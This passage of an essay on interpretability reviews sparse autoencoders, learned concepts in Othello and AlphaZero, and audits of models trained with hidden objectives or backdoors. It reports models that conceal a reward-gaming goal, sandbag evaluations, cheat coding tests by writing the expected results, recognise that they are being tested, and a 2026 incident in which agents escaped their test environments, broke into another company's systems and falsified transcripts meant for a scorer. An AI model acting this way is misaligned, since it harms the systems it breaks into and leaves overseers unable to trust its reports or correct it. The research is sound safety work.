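Like the probes, the latents typically described the board from the point of view of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". This supports the idea that dictionaries can reveal a model's own variables. But Karvonen and colleagues needed the true boards from 1,000 games to work out which latents reliably indicated which facts, and someone looking for a hidden diamond would not have comparable data.

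Othello may also be an unusually hard case for SAEs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the number of dictionary features active at once in an Othello model sometimes approached the 128 dimensions of its activations. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues typically found 10 to 20 active features in a layer with 512 neurons. A full board involves dozens of facts at once, so Othello largely lacks the sparsity that dictionary learning relies on.

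### Concepts that people do not have

Recognising a feature is difficult if no human concept matches it. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants by their skin texture and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. People can understand these features once someone points them out, but a stronger system might use concepts that even experts lack.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They took positions where AlphaZero had compared several lines of play and, for each position, looked for a sparse direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the chosen line than along the inferior ones. The search assumed that concepts are linear, and many of the directions it found were already familiar or applied to only one position.

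They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and discarded the 97.6% of directions that failed. A second filter kept only directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Less than 2% of the original directions passed both filters.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player's score rose:

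| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it, while the grandmaster moved the bishop directly to its final square. The provoked pawn move weakened the black king's position, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster understood the point of the provocation after seeing the solution.

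These results suggest that people can sometimes learn a concept from a network's internals, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. A correct answer meant only that the player chose AlphaZero's move. Chess also has the advantage that people can check a plan by playing it out.

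### Whether different systems share concepts

People would have less to learn if most systems arrived at similar concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to expect this in his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that only a small summary of most physical systems matters to anything far away, so a wide range of learners will discover the same summaries. For example, someone across the room from a box of gas can predict a good deal from its temperature and pressure without knowing the position of any molecule. If the hypothesis is true, any good predictor probably has a counterpart to people's concept of a diamond.

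Christiano and colleagues thought language models might mostly think in human concepts, but they worried more about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's internal computations don't resemble abstractions at all. The Othello results fit an intermediate position. The model tracked something close to the human board, but it used a different variable from the one people had looked for, and the championship model apparently depended on more than the board. A model can therefore converge on a useful summary without having a single feature that matches each human concept.

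Comparisons between networks provide some evidence that they share features. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they had learned highly similar board features. Because these were all neural networks trained on the same task, their similarity is weaker evidence about whether networks share concepts with people, who have different bodies, senses and goals.

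Superposition makes such comparisons unreliable if they use raw activations. Liu and colleagues showed that standard similarity measures depend on the overlaps between feature directions, the same matrix WᵀW as in the toy model, as well as on which features two networks share. Suppose two networks each store four uncorrelated, equally variable features in two dimensions. One stores features 1 and 2 as opposites, and 3 and 4 as opposites. The other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Liu and colleagues' formula for a common measure gives

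similarity = (sum of products of matching entries) / (product of the matrices' lengths) = 4 / (√8 × √8) = 0.5

although the networks represent exactly the same features. Now take two networks that each give three features a dimension of their own but share only two of those features. Their similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3), or about 0.67. The pair that shares less thus looks more alike.

Comparing SAE latents can reduce this distortion. Liu and colleagues found that latents from separately trained vision and language models matched better than the models' raw activations, as one would expect if the models share features in superposition. This evidence is limited, because SAEs trained on similar data could impose similar structure of their own, and SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds can produce quite different dictionaries.

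### Where people cannot check

Even with a perfect dictionary, we would not know which feature means that the diamond is in the vault. A predictor might have one feature, D, for whether the diamond is there and another, B, for whether people will believe it is there, each with value 0 or 1. D = B on every example that people can label correctly, so a linear probe that computes aD + bB fits those examples perfectly whenever a + b = 1. If training favours small weights, it will choose a = b = 1/2. After undetected tampering, D is 0 and B is 1, so the probe outputs 0.5, which doesn't tell us whether the diamond is there. Choosing between the two features therefore involves the same ambiguity as choosing between the translator and the simulator.

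A dictionary that lists D and B separately would still be an improvement. The two normally occur together, so people could search for inputs on which only one is active, without knowing beforehand what kind of tampering to look for. But the dictionary may not list them separately if they always occur together in its training data. An SAE with an L1 penalty reduces that penalty by merging two such features, as it does when it absorbs "starts with S" into "short". If D and B have perpendicular directions of equal length, the merged latent would fire at half its usual strength when only B was active. The reconstruction would then miss half of the vector's squared length, an error that might at least serve as a warning.

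Interventions distinguish the features better, as they did in the Othello model. If researchers switch off D, the predictor should forecast the consequences of a missing diamond, such as a robber trying to sell it. If they switch off B, it should forecast the consequences of people noticing a theft, such as a call to the police. People can recognise these consequences even if they can't detect the tampering. The test becomes less useful as a system's plans grow harder to follow, because people must know what should happen after each change. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after further training, because the model could learn a more efficient representation of diamonds while the old feature remains but changes meaning.

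## Whether features reveal the goals of capable systems

Someone who could read from a predictor's activations whether a diamond was still in its vault would still not know whether the system was trying to keep it there. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that features would also help reveal what a system was trying to do, and much of their interest in superposition came from that hope.

### A list of every feature as a safety argument

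"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that listing a model's features could give people confidence that it would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive them. Testing can't provide this confidence, because nobody can try every input. But a network has a finite number of parts. If people could list all its features and check that none belonged to a certain kind of circuit, they could conclude that the model had no such circuit, whatever the input. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", problems nobody had thought to test for.

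Superposition makes it hard to list a model's features. Without it, one could find an interpretable direction, subtract it from the activations, and look for the next one in what remained. This fails when features overlap, as with three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane. Subtracting everything along d₁ = (1, 0) turns d₂ and d₃ into (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). These lie on one line, so the next subtraction removes both, and the search ends with two directions instead of three.

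Elhage and colleagues thought that studying features in a narrow set of texts would not be enough to support a safety claim, because the claim also has to hold for inputs unlike any that researchers have studied. Someone who studied only legal contracts, for example, might still find perpendicular directions for the features in those texts, since features that occur together tended to be perpendicular in the toy networks.

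Even a complete list of a model's features would almost certainly include one for deception, because a model needs to represent deception to follow a spy novel or recognise a scam. Researchers therefore could not settle the matter by looking for the absence of such a feature. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned against reading much into their existence. Elhage and colleagues had suggested a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. For instance, researchers might want to show that such features never help determine the model's answers to its user. Interference weights complicate this claim, since overlapping features have connections that serve no purpose. Researchers would have to show instead that any effect is too small to matter, and justify that threshold for inputs they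 had never seen.

Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous feature, and that a dictionary would include it, if it exists, with probability c. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

0.1(1 − c) / (0.1(1 − c) + 0.9)

This is 1.1% if c is 0.9, 5.3% if c is 0.5, and 9.1% if c is 0.1. Nobody knows c for a real dictionary, and the usual quality scores give little information about it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an SAE could miss half or nine tenths of a model's features and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

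The value of c is probably lowest for the features that matter most here. A feature active once in 100 billion tokens would most likely be absent from the 8 billion activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. A feature active only when a model had a real chance to escape oversight could easily be that rare. Even when a dictionary has the right latent, absorption can keep it from activating on some inputs where the feature is present.

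If neurons are as readable as the 2026 studies suggest, part of this problem disappears, because the list of neurons is already complete. Tigges and colleagues also had research agents write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so auditors may not have to wait for a rare trigger to appear. The descriptions can still be incomplete, because a neuron with one well-understood function may have another that nobody has noticed. A list of neurons also leaves out whatever the attention layers do.

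### Concepts, dispositions and goals

A model can have a concept of a goal without pursuing it. For example, a chatbot that has read about people who rate chatbots' answers probably has a concept of pleasing them. If it puts chocolate in every recipe, that habit is a disposition to act. Its stated aim may be to help people cook. Pleasing the raters is a goal that steers its planning if it adds chocolate because it predicts they will score the recipe higher.

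A habit and a goal can lead to different behavior in a new situation. Suppose the chatbot learns that the raters have come to prefer garlic. If it adds chocolate only out of habit, it will probably keep doing so, but if it plans to please the raters, it will switch to garlic. An active feature may be good evidence of a concept, and repeated observation is good evidence of a disposition. But to show that a goal steers planning, researchers have to change the circumstances, or the model's representation of the goal, and check that the model's choice of means changes accordingly.

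A model may have a disposition without having a feature dedicated to it. Dennett recalled a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program represented that aim, which resulted from rules about other things. A language model's tendency to seek influence could arise in the same way.

### Retargeting the search

In a 2022 proposal called "retarget the search", John Wentworth described how researchers might read and replace a capable system's goal. He expected such systems to contain a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as input and looks for plans to achieve it. Hard problems break up into many smaller ones, so a search that accepts any subgoal is more useful than one built for a single purpose. If the system also expresses the goal in its own internal concepts, researchers could find the input that holds the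 goal and write a better one there.

In a simple version, the system chooses the plan a that maximises

g · f(a)

where f(a) lists the features of the outcome it predicts, and g gives the weight of each feature. Suppose the features are approval and honesty. A flattering answer leads to (0.9, 0.2) and a frank one to (0.6, 0.9). With g = (1, 0), the system flatters, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. If researchers overwrite g with (0, 1), it answers frankly, and all its knowledge and planning ability stay as they were.

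Reading g would provide information that behaviour does not. The system flatters whenever the weight on approval is more than about 2.3 times the weight on honesty, so flattery alone can't distinguish a system that ignores honesty from one that values it a little. A network could also flatter out of habit, without having any g.

The proposal works only if the system stores its goal in one place, separate from its knowledge, and in concepts that people can identify. The replacement goal must also be among those concepts, which is why Wentworth relied on his natural abstraction hypothesis. A system made up of many habits, each tied to particular contexts, has no single goal to overwrite. The Othello edits are only a partial precedent, because they changed the model's representation of the board, not its task.

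A direction that reveals how a model is disposed to behave may be useless for controlling that behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues studied 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models about to misbehave in this way. Steering along it switched off the backdoors no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

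### A model with a hidden objective

The chatbot that adds chocolate resembles a model that Marks and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2025. During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned something closer to a goal than a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this goal.

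Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them discovered the objective. The successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the other team could only send it prompts. Several techniques helped, including inspecting SAE latents, searching the training data, and trying to provoke revealing answers.

This experiment is the best-known success at reading a model's goal, but its design does not show how much of that success came from examining the model's internals and how much from searching its training data. Once a latent or an odd answer had suggested reward models as a topic, investigators could search the training data for it and find the invented documents. Developers do have their own training data, but it would contain no documents describing a goal that arose by accident.

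In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to turn the description back into a vector. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. AI agents that used these descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without that model's training data.

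The method describes one activation at a time instead of producing a list of features, so it can't support a claim about everything a model represents. Training only requires the two copies to use words in the same way, so the descriptions don't have to be true or even understandable. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with independent methods.

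### Audits with and without internals

Testing tools on one model with one objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers taught the behaviours using either conversations that demonstrate them or documents that describe them. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that kept the secret or KTO, which also penalised answers that revealed it.

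The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools did not use internals. They had a second language model write many varied prompts and ran the target on all of them, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Five tools did use internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates activations from the middle of a model into words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

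| Behaviour taught through | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

An extra tool can do harm by distracting the agent. When the researchers steered target models towards honesty, for example, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

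SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they made a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the tools that generate prompts. Another model cheats on impossible coding tasks by writing in the expected test results. There, the SAE pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

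These results measure what a fairly weak agent did with a tool, which may be much less than the tool makes possible. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve. Most of the 14 behaviours are dispositions, and the agent only had to name the behaviour, not find out whether a goal lay behind it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary answers, which favours tools that generate many such answers.

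A model's internals should matter more when its behaviour reveals little. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, can imitate a weaker model, and their answers may look the same. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 auditing game on sandbagging, access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging.

### Personas and unspoken beliefs

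Researchers have also found internal signs of problems that nobody planted directly. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared a model's SAE latents before and after such training. Several that became more active seemed to represent character types. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. Increasing its activation made the original model misbehave, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better.

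The researchers provoked the problem deliberately but did not choose its general form, so the latent helped explain why narrow training had broad effects. Steering worked in both directions, which is stronger evidence than a label based on activating texts. Still, a persona is a broad disposition, and knowing that a model is imitating a villain does not reveal which outcome, if any, its plans are meant to achieve.

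During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model represented the situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its answer. Anthropic's researchers also searched the model for relevant SAE latents using contrastive prompts, which differ mainly in the property of interest. They detected a belief about the situation, which matters for reading goals because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, as the steering experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested.

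In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried auditing models without a dictionary. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them, by automated descriptions, and by a readout called the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* explain that the lens estimates which words a vector inside a model tends to promote, using derivatives averaged over many positions in text. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

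Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this method to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment, and traits learned from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The fine-tuning had reused the neurons' existing functions, and the comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours. This result is encouraging for developers who want to check a late stage of training. But the method requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour, and there may be no such version if a goal develops gradually during the main training.

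Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check the result with test questions. Shone and Dunlap examined unlearning methods using questions about cybersecurity, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Behavioural tests could easily miss this problem.

### Planted goals and unplanned ones

Nearly all the evidence about finding hidden goals comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, often called model organisms. These models are useful because someone knows the right answer, as with the artificial data in the toy experiments, but in both cases the results may not carry over to ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on a narrow topic changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A goal that developed over all of training might be spread more widely across those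 representations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily tools can find it. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of military topics. They trained each quirk with seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from the training method.

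In the most realistic method, the researchers changed part of the data in a normal stage of the model's original training, to approximate data from which the quirk would arise naturally. Models trained this way were often harder to interpret than those given the quirk afterwards. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still. Differences between the other methods followed no consistent pattern across quirks, tools and types of model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

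*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a related problem in two public collections of models with planted behaviours. Some training recipes made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning less natural, and measures of this damage predicted how well interpretability methods recovered the planted behaviour. A method's score can therefore depend partly on side effects of the training used to plant the behaviour.

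Both studies show that the success rate on planted behaviours is not a safe estimate of the rate on unplanned ones, but they don't show that unplanned goals are always harder to identify. Even the most realistic quirks were deliberate and simple, and a preference for Italian food involves little planning. Emergent misalignment is a better model of unplanned goals because its broad effects are not in the training data, but it still starts with a narrow dataset that someone chose.

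In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident could have provided evidence about what features reveal when behaviour is unplanned. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. Some agents had looked for ways to edit these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and neither of the two published reports mentions an analysis of its activations, so it is not known whether features would have revealed what the agents were trying to do.

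### Disagreement about what to expect

Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools make errors and leave out part of what a model computes, and showing that a model has no deceptive thoughts is much harder than finding one. He did not think tests of behaviour would be reliable enough either. He recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, each of which might catch what the others miss. This approach gives up the universal claim that Elhage and colleagues had hoped to make, but it can still use tools that only sometimes find a problem.

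Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further that month, arguing that it was misguided to try to explain networks through their smallest mechanisms. Large networks are complex systems, like weather or a brain, and they doubted that anyone could compress one into an explanation short enough to understand. They preferred to study representations from the top down, starting with properties such as honesty that are spread over many parts. Their objection is much stronger against attempts to list every feature than against audits, which need only one informative clue. The top-down approach also faces the problem that detecting a disposition does not guarantee control over it.

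Cammarata drew almost the opposite conclusion in October 2026, writing that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. If neurons are readable, the objection that nobody can find the right parts is much weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about compression remains, because a model with hundreds of thousands of readable neurons active at once could still have a goal that no one can see in any of them.

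Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to pursue a complete decomposition, has also changed its priorities. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aims include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents have created demand for such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

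Lindsey also expects methods that rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* all rely on what a model writes, so their advantage over tools that examine its internals may not last.
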